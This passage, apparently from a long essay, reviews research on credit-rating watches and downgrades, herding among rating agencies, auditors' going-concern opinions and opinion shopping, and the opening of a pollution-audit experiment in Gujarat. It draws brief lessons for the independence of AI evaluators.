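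However, Moody's itself decides whether a watch ends in a downgrade, so it could look prescient by downgrading most of the companies it had put on watch. Defaults are a better test because the agency doesn't decide them. *Herding Behavior and Rating Convergence among Credit Rating Agencies* (Lugo, Croce and Faff, 2014) cites research for Moody's by Hamilton and Cantor, who predicted defaults significantly better when they treated a borrower on negative watch as if its rating were two notches lower. So a negative watch signals about as much additional default risk as a two-notch downgrade.

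Many downgrades come without a watch. Among listed companies in Hirsch and Bannier's sample, Moody's made 2,435 downgrades after it formalized the watch in October 1991, and only 40% of them followed one. Binici and Hutchison (2018), in *Do credit rating agencies provide valuable information in market evaluation of sovereign*, found the same share for governments. The three big agencies made 204 downgrades across 56 countries from 2004 to 2012, and the country was on negative watch in 81 cases. Including outlooks raises that count to 193, or 95%, and the typical warning had been in place for about four months.

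Binici and Hutchison also found that outlooks and watches frequently led to no rating change, so this coverage came with many false alarms. The agencies gave advance notice of only two-thirds of upgrades, so governments got more warning of bad news than of good. This is some evidence against the idea that agencies generally avoid early warnings. But the figures measure notice before the downgrade rather than before the trouble itself, so an agency that noticed a problem, kept quiet for a year, issued an outlook and downgraded four months later would still count as having warned early.

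### How much of the news comes with the watch

If investors learn something from a watch, share prices should move when the agency announces it. Chakravarty and colleagues measured this with abnormal returns, the part of a company's share price change that market-wide movements don't explain. For companies that Moody's put on negative watch and later downgraded, shares fell 7.1% in the seven days around the watch and another 5.0% in the seven days around the downgrade. Nearly 60% of the combined fall came with the early warning.

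That share may be too high, because agencies often announce a watch in response to an event such as a merger, and investors react to the event as well. Although the watch came before the downgrade, the companies' stock had already lost almost a fifth of its value before the watch began, and large investors' sales of the stock rose sharply in the week before it.

For governments, Binici and Hutchison used the price of credit default swaps, which are contracts that insure a lender against default. The price is quoted in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a price of 100 means it costs $100,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt. They adjusted for changes in inflation, stock prices, commodity prices and general market anxiety, which could have affected both the ratings and the swap prices.

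A negative watch raised the price of insurance by about 39 basis points and a downgrade raised it by about 71. An upgrade lowered it by only 9, and positive outlooks and watches had no measurable effect. These figures are averages, and the effects differed greatly between emerging and advanced economies. In emerging economies, a negative watch raised the price by 90 basis points, while the estimated effect of the downgrade was only 21 and not clearly different from zero. In advanced economies, the watch had little effect, but a negative outlook raised the price by 26 basis points and a downgrade raised it by 89.

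Binici and Hutchison conclude that a downgrade moves prices most when no outlook or watch came before it, and has no effect when the country was already on watch. Their evidence is weaker than this suggests. The estimated effect of downgrading a country on watch was 70 basis points, almost exactly the average for all downgrades, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

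Their largest estimate, about 360 basis points, is for downgrades of countries that were not on negative outlook. But they counted only 35 such downgrades, and in 24 of them the country was on negative watch, so most weren't surprises. When they combined the two signals, the estimated rise was instead larger after an outlook or watch (75 basis points) than without either (33). Only 11 downgrades came with no signal, which is too few to settle the matter. The record for governments shows that investors learn something new from a negative watch, but it doesn't show that they learn nothing more from the downgrade itself.

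### Whether a watch prompts repairs

Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits described the watch as a bargain in which a company repairs its finances to keep its rating. S&P offered the energy company E.ON something like this in 2006. It put E.ON's debt on watch in February and said in August that, to keep a rating in the A category, E.ON would need cash flow from operations above 20% of its net debt.

Hirsch and Bannier tested this account against a simpler one, in which Moody's uses the watch only to gather information before deciding. In that case, Moody's should be as sure of a downgrade that follows a watch as of a direct one, and share prices should fall equally after both. Under the bargain, they argue, Moody's downgrades a company directly when it thinks the company can't repair its credit, and uses a watch when it thinks the company could but may not make the effort. Share prices should then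 fall further after a direct downgrade, because it is worse news.

Share prices fell by 3.99% in the three days around a direct downgrade and by 2.14% around a downgrade that followed a watch. Investors may have already reacted when the watch began, so Hirsch and Bannier also compared returns over the whole length of each watch with returns over an equally long period for direct downgrades. Share prices still fell more for direct downgrades, even though these averaged about 1.6 notches, slightly less than downgrades after a watch.

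This result fits the bargain but doesn't establish it. Moody's tended to use the watch for larger companies with more cash flow and less debt, and investors may react less to bad news about such companies whatever the agency does. The difference remained after Hirsch and Bannier adjusted for these characteristics, but they explained only a small part of Moody's choice, so an unobserved factor could still be responsible. Hirsch and Bannier also acknowledge that agencies may use the watch simply as an extra grade on the rating scale. A downgrade after a watch would then be a smaller step than a direct one, with no bargain involved.

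The larger gap is that Hirsch and Bannier inferred the repairs from share prices. They didn't measure whether being on watch led companies to pay off debt, sell assets or make other changes. The rating record also can't show which of the 36% of negative watches that didn't end in a downgrade were successful repairs and which were false alarms.

AI evaluators could check for repairs more directly. An evaluator that finds a weakness in a model's safeguards can repeat the test after the developer reports a fix, and publish both results. The second result would show whether the fix worked, although the developer might have made it without the warning.

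### Who moves first

It can be hard to say which agency led. All three agencies had Ireland at their highest rating at the start of 2009. Binici and Hutchison record that S&P issued a negative outlook in early January and Moody's did the same at the end of the month. Fitch went straight to a negative watch in March. S&P downgraded Ireland at the end of March and Fitch followed in early April, while Moody's only put it on watch in mid-April and didn't downgrade it until July. So Moody's issued its first warning before Fitch did, but downgraded Ireland three months after Fitch.

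Klusak and colleagues used a strict rule to identify the leader. They searched the ratings of 102 governments that all three agencies rated between January 2000 and January 2019 for episodes in which a country's credit changed direction. A downgrade episode can begin only if all three agencies last moved the rating up, or have left it unchanged for at least five years. All three must then downgrade the country within a five-year span. The agency that downgrades first is the leader. The rule excludes outlooks and watches, so an agency that warned first and downgraded last would count as a follower.

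This rule produced 55 downgrade episodes. S&P went first in 62% of them, Moody's in 24% and Fitch in 15%. S&P's lead was even clearer in the ten episodes in which a country fell from investment grade to speculative grade, where it was the first to make that cut in eight cases, Moody's in two and Fitch in none. When Moody's followed another agency, its downgrade typically came 313 days later. The result barely changed when Klusak and colleagues shortened the permitted gap from five years to one.

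S&P's lead in this market doesn't extend to all others. Güttler and Wahrenburg (2007) found that Moody's tended to act before S&P on companies close to default. Chen and colleagues (2019) analysed 35 countries separately and found that S&P led in most of them, but that no agency led in all. In the American mortgage crisis, Fitch usually downgraded first. An agency's willingness to move first therefore seems to depend at least partly on what it is rating and what it stands to lose there.

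### What a downgrade costs the agency

Most governments pay for their ratings and can cancel the contract if they dislike the result. Klusak and colleagues suspected that the first agency to downgrade a government would suffer for it while the others kept their clients.

They mention several governments that ended contracts with S&P. Turkey did so in January 2013, by their account after a series of downgrades. Saudi Arabia cancelled after S&P downgraded it ahead of rival agencies, and S&P then lost other Saudi business. In April 2019, the state oil company, Saudi Aramco, left S&P out of the rating of its first big international bond, worth $12 billion. Individual analysts can suffer too. In 2012, Italian prosecutors brought market manipulation charges against analysts at S&P and Fitch who had worked on downgrades of Italy. The court acquitted all of them, but the case took five years.

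To find out whether such cases formed a pattern, Klusak and colleagues searched S&P's press releases for cases where S&P had withdrawn a rating at the government's request or continued to rate a country without being paid. They treated both as signs of a cancelled contract. They then estimated how a downgrade affected the chance that the contract had ended three years later, allowing for differences between years and regions.

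Their headline result is that a downgrade by S&P leads to a "2.4% increase" in the chance of a cancelled contract. This means 2.4 percentage points, because the estimate of 0.024 comes from a linear probability model, which estimates changes in the probability itself. A government with a 10% chance of cancelling would therefore go to 12.4%, not 10.24%. At that rate, S&P would lose about one contract for every 42 downgrades. The estimate was 3.3 points for governments with less than $100 billion of debt and close to zero for larger borrowers.

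The 2.4 points apply to any downgrade by S&P, whether or not it acted first, so the result doesn't show that S&P loses contracts because it goes first. Klusak and colleagues included a separate term for being first, which would have been positive if moving first carried an extra penalty. The estimate was negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and they acknowledge that they found no specific evidence of an extra penalty. They describe the result as a first-mover penalty because S&P usually moved first. To test that properly, they would need to know how many contracts Moody's and Fitch lost when they followed, but those data were not widely available.

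The list of cancellations raises further doubts. It contains only 22 countries and territories, and S&P announced 14 of the cancellations on a single day, February 24, 2011. One of the 14 was France, which held the top rating from all three agencies until 2012, so a downgrade can't have been the reason for its cancellation. Klusak and colleagues also count a contract as cancelled in every later year, so a downgrade that came after the cancellation could add to the apparent penalty.

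Klusak and colleagues' measure of moving first also leaves out downgrades that the other two agencies didn't both match within five years. An agency is most exposed in those cases, because its client can point to other agencies that disagree. They doubt that many governments would cancel over a single agency's downgrade, since this might send a bad signal to investors. But a study that omits lone downgrades can't measure how often governments punish an agency for one.

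The results for S&P's market share were similar. Three years after a downgrade, the share of the region's countries that S&P rated was about 0.2 percentage points lower, equivalent to a tenth of one country. S&P lost share to Moody's, but not clearly to Fitch. It also did not reliably lose more share when it had been the first to downgrade.

If fear of losing contracts were making S&P hold back, its lead in downgrading should have shrunk after the cancellations of 2011 to 2015. Moody's was marginally faster to downgrade between 2010 and 2014, but S&P was further ahead between 2015 and 2018 than in any earlier period, though this is based on only 12 episodes. Governments also have reasons not to cancel. Klusak and colleagues found in 2017 that when a government stopped paying for its rating, its country's banks became more likely to be downgraded.

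This evidence supports at most a modest penalty for downgrading small countries. S&P rated 127 countries at the start of 2019, so losing one reduced its coverage by less than 1%, whereas AI evaluators have only a handful of frontier developers to lose.

### When the first mover has few followers

When one agency warns first, the others don't necessarily follow. Lugo and colleagues studied this in the American mortgage crisis, when all three agencies were reconsidering thousands of similar securities at about the same time. Banks had pooled home loans and sold claims on the repayments in slices called tranches, with the lowest tranches taking the first losses. The study covers 9,242 tranches that at least one agency downgraded or put on negative watch between June 2007 and July 2011.

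Fitch, the smallest of the three, was usually the first to downgrade. Of the tranches it rated together with S&P, Fitch downgraded 64% first and S&P 22%, with the rest on the same day. Against Moody's, Fitch was first in 55% of cases and Moody's in 38%. But Moody's and S&P had put nearly half of the tranches they downgraded on negative watch beforehand, compared with 17% for Fitch. When Lugo and colleagues counted watches as well as downgrades, Fitch's lead over Moody's shrank to 52% against 46%, so most of Moody's apparent slowness came from its preference for issuing a warning before downgrading.

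Fitch may have had less to lose by moving first. It had rated most new tranches earlier in the decade but only a quarter of them by early 2007, so it had fewer clients to offend. Lugo and colleagues don't test this explanation.

To see who followed whom, the study used a hazard model, a method for studying how long it takes for something to happen. Here, the hazard is the rate at which Moody's downgrades tranches it has not yet downgraded. The model estimates how much this rate rises once another agency has downgraded the same tranche. Suppose Moody's normally downgrades 10 of every 1,000 remaining tranches a week. If a downgrade by S&P raises the hazard by 141%, Moody's will downgrade about 24 a week of every 1,000 remaining tranches that S&P has already downgraded.

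The estimates were as follows:

| Agency that had already downgraded | Rise in Moody's rate | Rise in S&P's rate | Rise in Fitch's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | – | 145% | 59% |
| S&P | 141% | – | 64% |
| Fitch | 21% | 68% | – |

Moody's and S&P responded strongly to each other and much less to Fitch, although Fitch was usually first. Fitch responded to Moody's far more than Moody's responded to Fitch. Fitch and S&P influenced each other about equally, though S&P had slightly more influence when watches were also counted.

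When the agencies had disagreed about a tranche before the crisis, Fitch also tended to come down to its rivals' ratings, while they were less inclined to come down to Fitch's. If Moody's had given the lower rating, Fitch downgraded the tranche faster, with a hazard 32% higher. If Fitch had given the lower rating, neither Moody's nor S&P downgraded it any faster. By July 2011, Fitch and Moody's were 8 to 13 percentage points more likely to agree on a tranche if Fitch had started with the higher rating. For Fitch and S&P, the difference was 13 to 23 points.

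This is roughly what Mariano's model of reputation predicts. Ignoring Fitch may have been rational, since Lugo and colleagues cite research by Gaillard that found its ratings of government bonds slightly less accurate than its rivals'. But if the same pattern holds among AI evaluators, a small or new group could be the first to publish a serious concern without prompting better-known groups to act.

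### Imitation or the same news

Agencies responding to the same news at different speeds could in principle explain everything in the table above. If so, a string of downgrades is not evidence that the later agencies were waiting for others to downgrade first.

Klusak and colleagues do little to exclude this possibility. Their rule is meant to ensure that the three agencies were responding to the same deterioration. That is sensible for deciding who was quickest, but it selects the cases in which shared news is most likely. They also used a hazard model and found that a downgrade by one agency made downgrades by the others much more likely. That result is partly built into the sample, because an episode counts only if all three agencies eventually downgrade. The study is good evidence about the order in which the agencies acted, but weak evidence about whether the first influenced the rest.

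A five-year window can also group together downgrades that had different causes. S&P and Fitch downgraded Greece in late 2004, but Moody's didn't until December 2009, when Europe's debt crisis was beginning. Klusak and colleagues count these downgrades as one episode, the only exception they make to their five-year limit. Moody's was last, but it was probably reacting to something that S&P could not have known about in 2004.

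Lugo and colleagues answer this better. They adjusted for the quality of the underlying loans and for monthly changes in the cushion protecting each tranche from losses. They also tried including the cushion's size up to three months later, in case the agencies had anticipated its decline. Private news that reached all the agencies at once could still explain why their downgrades came close together, but not why Moody's responded so much more to S&P than to Fitch. If the two larger agencies got the news before Fitch, they should have downgraded first, but they usually didn't.

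Similar methods are harder to rule out as an explanation. Before the crisis, Moody's and S&P gave the same rating to 75% of the tranches they both rated, while each agreed with Fitch on only about 20%. Two agencies that analyse mortgages in much the same way would tend to reach the same conclusion at about the same time, even if they ignored each other. This could explain much of the strong link between Moody's and S&P. The best evidence of imitation in either study is that Fitch responded to Moody's much more than Moody's did to Fitch. Similar methods don't easily explain that difference, because similarity works equally in both directions.

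Even so, Fitch's motive is unclear. It may have learned something from Moody's downgrades, or it may have wanted the safety of agreeing with a larger rival.

European rules may help researchers tell whether rating agencies copy each other or react to the same news. Agencies that rate governments there must publish a calendar each December of their rating announcements for the following year, with no more than three dates per country. When bad news breaks in March, one agency may have a date in April and another in August for reasons unrelated to the news. Researchers could check whether, after similar news, the August agency is harsher when the April agency has just downgraded than when it has not. This test would come much closer to showing influence than comparing dates the agencies chose themselves. The calendar can also delay a warning, since an agency with a date in August may have to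 justify acting sooner.

Herding will be even harder to detect among AI evaluators. A developer decides when each evaluator gets access to a new model, and often when the model is released, so several reports may appear in the same week only because of the developer's schedule. An evaluator that publishes later may have started later. If evaluators recorded when they got access, when they first saw a problem and when they learned of their peers' findings, outsiders could eventually tell whether an evaluator that published late had found the problem late or waited to disclose it.

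## What audit records show about going-concern warnings

Auditors must sign a report on every client every year, whereas rating agencies choose when to issue an outlook or a watch. If an audit report contains no going-concern opinion, readers can infer that the auditor had no substantial doubt about the company's survival. Researchers can therefore check whether auditors were right both when they gave a warning and when they didn't. AI evaluators have no such annual duty, so the absence of a warning from them is hard to interpret.

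### How an auditor reaches the opinion

When an ordinary audit raises substantial doubt about a client's survival, the auditor's opinion depends on management's plans for getting through the year. Typical plans are to sell assets, renegotiate debts, postpone spending or raise money from the owners. Under AS 2415, the American standard for audits of listed companies, the auditor judges whether the plans would be enough and whether management can carry them out. If so, the report can omit the going-concern warning, though the auditor still considers whether the notes to the accounts should describe the trouble.

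A hypothetical company has $10 million in cash, expects to lose $8 million over the coming year, and has to repay a $12 million loan in October, which would leave it $10 million short. Management plans to sell a warehouse for $6 million and have the bank extend $5 million of the loan. If the buyer has signed and the bank has agreed in writing, the company gets through the year with $1 million left. If the bank has only agreed to consider the extension, the auditor can't count on it, and the company is still $4 million short. The auditor's opinion may therefore depend on a letter from the bank, and the bank may want to see the audit report before writing one.

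This resembles the bargain that Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits saw in a rating agency's credit watch, except that investors can see a watch but don't learn that an auditor and a client are discussing a rescue. The discussion may also take time. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Blay, Moon and Paterson (2016) studied financially distressed American companies with smaller auditors. Reports with a first going-concern opinion came out an average of 101 days after the financial year ended, compared with 80 days for reports without one. The extra three weeks could reflect more careful work, harder negotiation or both.

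Investors often sense trouble before the auditor's report appears. *Does the market know?* found that shares of companies about to receive a going-concern opinion did 9.98% worse than those of similar distressed companies over the 30 days before the announcement. American accounting rules now require managers to make their own going-concern assessment, and managers sometimes raise concerns when the auditor doesn't. Krishnan, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) examine such cases in *Management Going Concern Reporting by Firms Whose Auditors Are Not Concerned*.

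### Why most warnings are false alarms and many failures still come without one

The standard summary of the American record, *Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (Carson and colleagues, 2013), covers 2000 to 2010. Of 396 bankruptcies in that period, 60.10% followed a going-concern opinion, so auditors missed about four in ten. Yet 98.31% of the companies that received a going-concern opinion did not file for bankruptcy within a year.

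Both can be true because the first figure is a share of bankruptcies and the second is a share of warnings. About 238 bankruptcies followed a warning. If those were 1.69% of warnings, auditors issued about 14,000 warnings, or roughly 36 for every bankruptcy. Even if the same number of warnings had covered all 396 bankruptcies, 97% would still have been false alarms. The 98.31% therefore mainly reflects that warnings far outnumbered bankruptcies.

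Going-concern warnings appear to have had some predictive value. If 15% of all audit reports contained one, a rate within the range that Carson and colleagues found for 2000 to 2002, then about 80,000 reports had no warning. Of the companies that received those reports, 158, or 0.2%, went bankrupt within a year. On that assumption, a company with a warning was about eight times as likely to go bankrupt as one without.

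The way researchers count also inflates the false-alarm figure. A struggling company may receive the same opinion five years in a row, and each year it survives adds another false alarm. When Blay and colleagues counted only first opinions given to distressed companies, about 90% were false alarms, while auditors missed 47% of bankruptcies. A company can also close or be taken over without filing for bankruptcy, in which case the warning still counts as a false alarm. Hardies, Vandenhaute and Breesch (2018) point out in *An Analysis of Auditors' Going-Concern Reporting Accuracy in Private Firms* that some false alarms are warnings that prompted a company to save itself.

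These rates allow a rough estimate of how auditors weigh the two errors. If a missed failure costs an auditor *k* times as much as a false alarm, the auditor should warn whenever the chance of failure exceeds

*p** = 1 / (1 + *k*)

About 10% of the companies that received a first going-concern opinion went bankrupt within a year. If auditors issued these opinions only when the probability of bankruptcy exceeded a fixed threshold, that threshold can't have been higher than 10%. This would mean they treated a missed failure as at least nine times as bad as a false alarm, which suggests they weren't too timid to warn.

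Auditors still missed about half of the bankruptcies. Perhaps many of those companies looked fairly healthy when the auditor signed the report. Or auditors may hold back warnings about clients they can't afford to lose, while warning freely about the rest. An average across all clients fits either explanation.

### Scandals, lawsuits and large clients

Carson and colleagues found that going-concern opinions rose by more than two-thirds, from 9.82% of audit opinions in 2000 to 16.57% in 2002. Enron collapsed in between, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, soon followed. Auditors had just seen how much a missed failure could hurt them, which would raise *k* in the formula above and lower their threshold for warning. But the United States also had a recession in 2001, after the boom in internet shares ended, so more companies deserved a warning. The rise is good evidence that scandal changes the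 threshold, but some of it would probably have happened without the scandal.

Belgium is a cleaner example because the change came from a rule. In 2000, its auditors' institute issued a formal standard for auditing distressed companies. False alarms then increased and missed failures decreased, as one would expect from a lower threshold, according to research by Carcello and colleagues that Hardies and colleagues cite.

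Auditors in Belgium have little to fear from the courts. Hardies and colleagues could find only five lawsuits against auditors there since 2000, of which three were dismissed and two were settled. They studied 1,375 distressed private companies that ceased to exist within a year of their accounts between 2008 and 2013. Auditors had given no warning in 69.3% of cases, compared with about 40% of bankruptcies in the American synthesis. The Big 4, the largest international accounting firms, did no better than the rest. Fear of lawsuits could explain much of the gap between the countries, but the Belgian figure also includes mergers and takeovers, which auditors have less reason to warn about.

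The biggest difference within the Belgian data was between companies that had received a warning the year before and those that hadn't. Auditors failed to warn about only 5.3% of the first group, but about 87.4% of the second. Some companies in the second group may have deteriorated suddenly. Repeating a warning is also easier than giving a first one, because the client is no longer surprised and the auditor has already risked the relationship. A count of all warnings therefore makes assessors look more forthcoming than they are when they have to raise a concern for the first time, so anyone who scores AI evaluators should count first warnings separately.

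Among the largest American companies, auditors issued going-concern opinions in only 0.33% of cases, or about one in 300. This may be because large companies can sell a division or negotiate with their lenders, and so may survive trouble that would ruin a small company. Auditors may also hesitate to issue a warning because these companies pay the largest fees, and because they fear the damage if the warning caused a company to collapse. However, investors who lose money in a large collapse have more reason to sue, which gives auditors an incentive to warn them.

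Comparisons of large and small companies in similar financial condition give conflicting results. In Blay and colleagues' American sample, auditors were less likely to warn about larger companies, even after adjusting for losses, debts and cash flow. In the Belgian sample, auditors were more likely to have warned about larger failing companies after similar adjustments. Neither sample is enough to establish how size affects warnings about the very largest companies, because Blay and colleagues excluded Big 4 clients from this analysis and the Belgian companies were all private.

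### What a warning costs the auditor

The most obvious risk for an auditor who issues a going-concern warning is losing the client. Among Belgian companies that received a warning in 2001 or 2002 and survived the following year, 30% changed auditors at the next opportunity, according to a finding cited by Hardies and colleagues. The normal rate was about 5%. Punishment may not explain all of the difference, because a company short of cash may want a cheaper auditor, and its managers may have changed.

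Vanstraelen (2003), in *Going-concern opinions, auditor switching, and the self-fulfilling prophecy effect*, studied companies in Belgium, where the law requires them to engage an auditor for three years at a time. A client angry about a warning in the first year must keep the auditor for two more, while a client warned in the third year can retaliate almost at once by switching. Clients warned in the final year were four times as likely to switch auditors at the end of the term as those warned in the first two years.

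All the companies in this comparison had received a warning, so general differences between distressed and healthy companies can't explain the result. But a company warned in the first year has also had time to recover, which may give it less reason to want a new auditor. The result also covers only how clients behave. To find out whether auditors give in to the threat, researchers would need to test whether auditors warn equally troubled companies less often in third years than in first years, or vary the threat itself, as laboratory experiments do.

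Fixed terms might protect an AI evaluator in the same way, as long as the developer can't cut off access during the term. The protection would be weakest near renewal, and because the end date is fixed, outsiders would know when to be most suspicious of an evaluator that reports no concerns.

### Shopping for a better opinion

A company that expects a warning can dismiss its auditor and look for a more lenient one, a practice accountants call opinion shopping. For years, American researchers thought it didn't work, because they compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first and found no general improvement.

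Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, argued that researchers should instead compare the opinion a company would get if it kept its auditor with the one it would get if it switched. A company in decline may receive a warning from its new auditor and still have improved its chances of avoiding one by switching. Only one of the two opinions ever exists, so Lennox had to estimate the other. In *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (2002), Lennox applied this two-step method to American companies from 1996 to 1998.

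Lennox first estimates how a company's finances, its previous opinion and a change of auditor affect its chance of an unfavourable opinion. Most of the unfavourable opinions in the data were going-concern opinions. The model then produces each company's probability of an unfavourable opinion if it keeps its auditor and if it switches. In an invented example, with gaps about the size Lennox's estimates imply, a company with an unfavourable opinion last year has a 70% chance of another if it keeps its auditor and a 44% chance if it switches. For a company with a clean opinion last year, the chances are 3% and 4%. New auditors were less likely than old ones to repeat an unfavourable opinion, but slightly more likely to issue one after a clean opinion.

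In the second step, Lennox found that companies dismissed their auditors more often when they had more to gain from switching, and the relationship was far too strong to be chance. He classified 17% of the 828 dismissals as opinion shopping. By switching, these companies reduced their predicted chance of an unfavourable opinion by 18 percentage points on average, while the other companies that switched increased theirs by 1.7 points. The average reduction across all dismissals was less than two points, which is why the earlier studies missed it.

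The 17% estimate is probably too high, because it counts any company that switched auditors when switching lowered its predicted risk as a shopper, even if the company only wanted lower fees. Two other findings make the label more believable. The supposed shoppers dismissed their auditors an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for other companies. At companies with an audit committee (the board members who oversee the audit), the committee had approved only 38% of the supposed shopping dismissals, but 65% of the others. Committee members were presumably better placed than Lennox to know the managers' motives.

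The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) describes a larger study by Choi, Chung, Sonu and Zang, who examined about 3,560 distressed American companies over nine years and classified 57% as opinion shoppers. Only 16% of the shoppers received a going-concern opinion, compared with 28% of the others. A company could count as a shopper without changing auditors if it kept the one it had because switching would not have helped, which helps explain why the 57% is so high.

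Some of the gap between 16% and 28% is expected, because the researchers identified shoppers partly by whether their choice of auditor fitted a pattern that tends to avoid warnings. The difference among the 142 companies that went bankrupt is more troubling. In that group, 45% of the shoppers had clean opinions, compared with 19% of the others, so the shoppers' investors were more than twice as likely to get no warning, whatever the companies' motives. Shoppers that switched auditors also published more misstated accounts, while those that stayed with their auditor did not.

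A more benign account of opinion shopping is that companies leave auditors who would have raised a false alarm. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) examined American companies that switched offices within the same accounting firm between 2000 and 2017. These companies also succeeded in avoiding warnings, but those that did tended to have a low risk of bankruptcy and reported more reliable earnings afterwards. Both accounts may be true of different companies, since switching offices is a milder step than dismissing the firm.

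Studies from other countries suggest that methods of opinion shopping vary. Chen, Peng and colleagues, in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, found that Chinese companies obtained better opinions by having the partner in charge of their audit replaced. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that this did not work in Spain, where companies had to change audit firms to get a better opinion. Rules on the choice of firm may therefore fail to address pressure on individual auditors.

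Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model of rating agencies predicts more inflated ratings when agencies compete and when investors are trusting. Research on a related type of audit opinion, about whether a company's internal financial controls work, fits both predictions. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* found that companies shopped for favorable opinions mainly where auditors faced strong competition, and another study, summarized by the American Accounting Association, found more shopping when investors were optimistic. More AI evaluators would provide more opinions, but they would also make strict evaluators easier to avoid if developers can choose who evaluates them.

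The United States tightened oversight of auditors after Enron by creating a national regulator in 2003. Choi and colleagues found that opinion shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006 but then returned to its earlier level.

All this research relies on public records of which auditor each company used and when it changed auditors. A frontier developer does not have to announce that it has stopped inviting a strict evaluator, so the same behaviour could be common in AI without anyone being able to measure it.

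### Do warnings cause bankruptcies?

An auditor may also stay silent for fear that a warning will cause the bankruptcy it predicts, since a going-concern opinion can lead a bank to cancel the client's credit line. Vanstraelen found that these opinions significantly increased the probability of bankruptcy in Belgium, where companies depend heavily on loans. *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* found that, in periods of crisis, companies with a warning went bankrupt more often than distressed companies without one.

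If warnings are accurate, companies that receive them will fail more often even if the warnings have no effect. Auditors read the bank's letters and the board's minutes, while researchers usually have only the published accounts. Suppose that among companies with identical accounts, 10% of those with a warning fail and 2% of those without. If auditors can see hidden problems that raise the chance of failure from 1% to 12%, and nearly all the companies with these problems get a warning, the auditors' knowledge could explain the whole gap. If even the worst hidden problems raise the chance only to 6%, the warnings themselves must add at least four percentage points to the 10% failure rate.

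*Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?* (2021) turns this reasoning into a formal sensitivity analysis, which calculates how the estimated effect of a warning changes with assumptions about what auditors privately know. This is better than assuming that they have no private information. But the analysis also assumes that a warning never makes bankruptcy less likely, which rules out the possibility that warnings frighten some companies into saving themselves. It can therefore estimate the harm that warnings do, but not whether that harm outweighs the good.

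*Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* found that warnings had a stronger effect on failure around the accounting scandals and reforms of the early 2000s, but found no such increase in the global financial crisis. This is also a little odd, because if warnings cause failures by scaring lenders, they should be most dangerous when credit is scarce. The measured effect may therefore reflect changes in how auditors used warnings as well as how lenders reacted.

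Carson and colleagues' figures at least limit how often warnings can have caused bankruptcies in the United States. Since 98.31% of the companies with an opinion did not go bankrupt within a year, warnings can have caused bankruptcy in that time in at most 1.69% of cases, even if every company that went bankrupt would otherwise have survived. For first opinions to distressed companies, the limit is about 10%. A warning can do other damage, such as making loans more expensive, and some failures take longer than a year. Still, auditors who withhold a first warning for fear that it will destroy the client are usually mistaken.

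### When nearby auditors warn

Auditors also appear to influence one another. Seven of the eight auditors Blay and colleagues interviewed knew about going-concern opinions issued to listed companies in their state. A senior manager at a small firm said that, from a client's perspective, "no one wants to be the first" to receive one. If clients compare themselves with nearby companies, an auditor whose peers have already issued warnings should find it easier to discuss one with a client.

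Blay and colleagues calculated how often distressed companies in each state received a first going-concern opinion. They then examined 6,566 audits by firms outside the Big 4 from 2002 to 2011, and found that auditors warned more often when the rate in their state had been high the year before. The effect was modest, with a typical increase in the state's rate raising an auditor's chance of warning by 0.7 percentage points, from a base of 12.2%. The result held after adjusting for the client's finances and for local wages, unemployment and legal risk.

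If these auditors were learning something useful from their peers, their warnings should have been at least as accurate as other auditors'. Blay and colleagues compared the states with the lowest and highest warning rates in the previous year:

| | Lowest-rate states | Highest-rate states |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 1,129 | 2,202 |
| First warnings | 110 | 306 |
| False alarms, as a share of warnings | 90.9% | 95.4% |
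| Bankruptcies | 20 | 28 |
| Missed failures, as a share of bankruptcies | 50% | 50% |

The auditors in the highest-rate states warned more often and raised more false alarms, but they missed just as large a share of the bankruptcies. A lower threshold for warning should have let them catch more. Blay and colleagues suspect that recent warnings nearby were on these auditors' minds and made failure seem more likely than it was.

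The evidence is limited despite the large number of audits. Only 10 warnings in the lowest-rate states and 14 in the highest-rate states were followed by bankruptcy, and a gap in false alarms this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Part of the gap also arises because bankruptcies were rarer in the highest-rate states (1.3% of audits, against 1.8% in the lowest-rate states), which produces more false alarms even if auditors behave the same way. If bankruptcies had been equally common and auditors had still caught half of them, the gap would have shrunk from 4.5 points to about 2.7. However, the lower bankruptcy rate makes it harder to argue that auditors in the highest-rate states warned more because their local economies were worse.

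The effect did not appear after 2007 or among Big 4 auditors, who told the interviewers that they worked on a national scale. The finding is therefore limited to small firms in one period, but it complicates the usual worry that herding keeps assessors quiet, because they can also warn together without knowing any more than before.

AI evaluators are more like the small firms than the Big 4, since the field is tiny and its members often work together. When a second evaluator repeats a first one's concern, readers will need to know whether the second ran its own tests before treating the two warnings as separate evidence.

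## Experiments that changed assessors' incentives

Audit records can't show whether auditors give in to client pressure, because lenient and strict auditors may have different kinds of clients. Experiments avoid this problem. The most informative one involved pollution auditors in India, whose readings others could check by repeating the measurements.

### False readings in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't keep a client for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000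 rupees ($480) for an audit, when doing the work properly at a textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their study covered all 473 plants that needed these private audits in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240, the control group, continued as before. The new rules had four parts:

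- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically 10 days after the auditor's visit.
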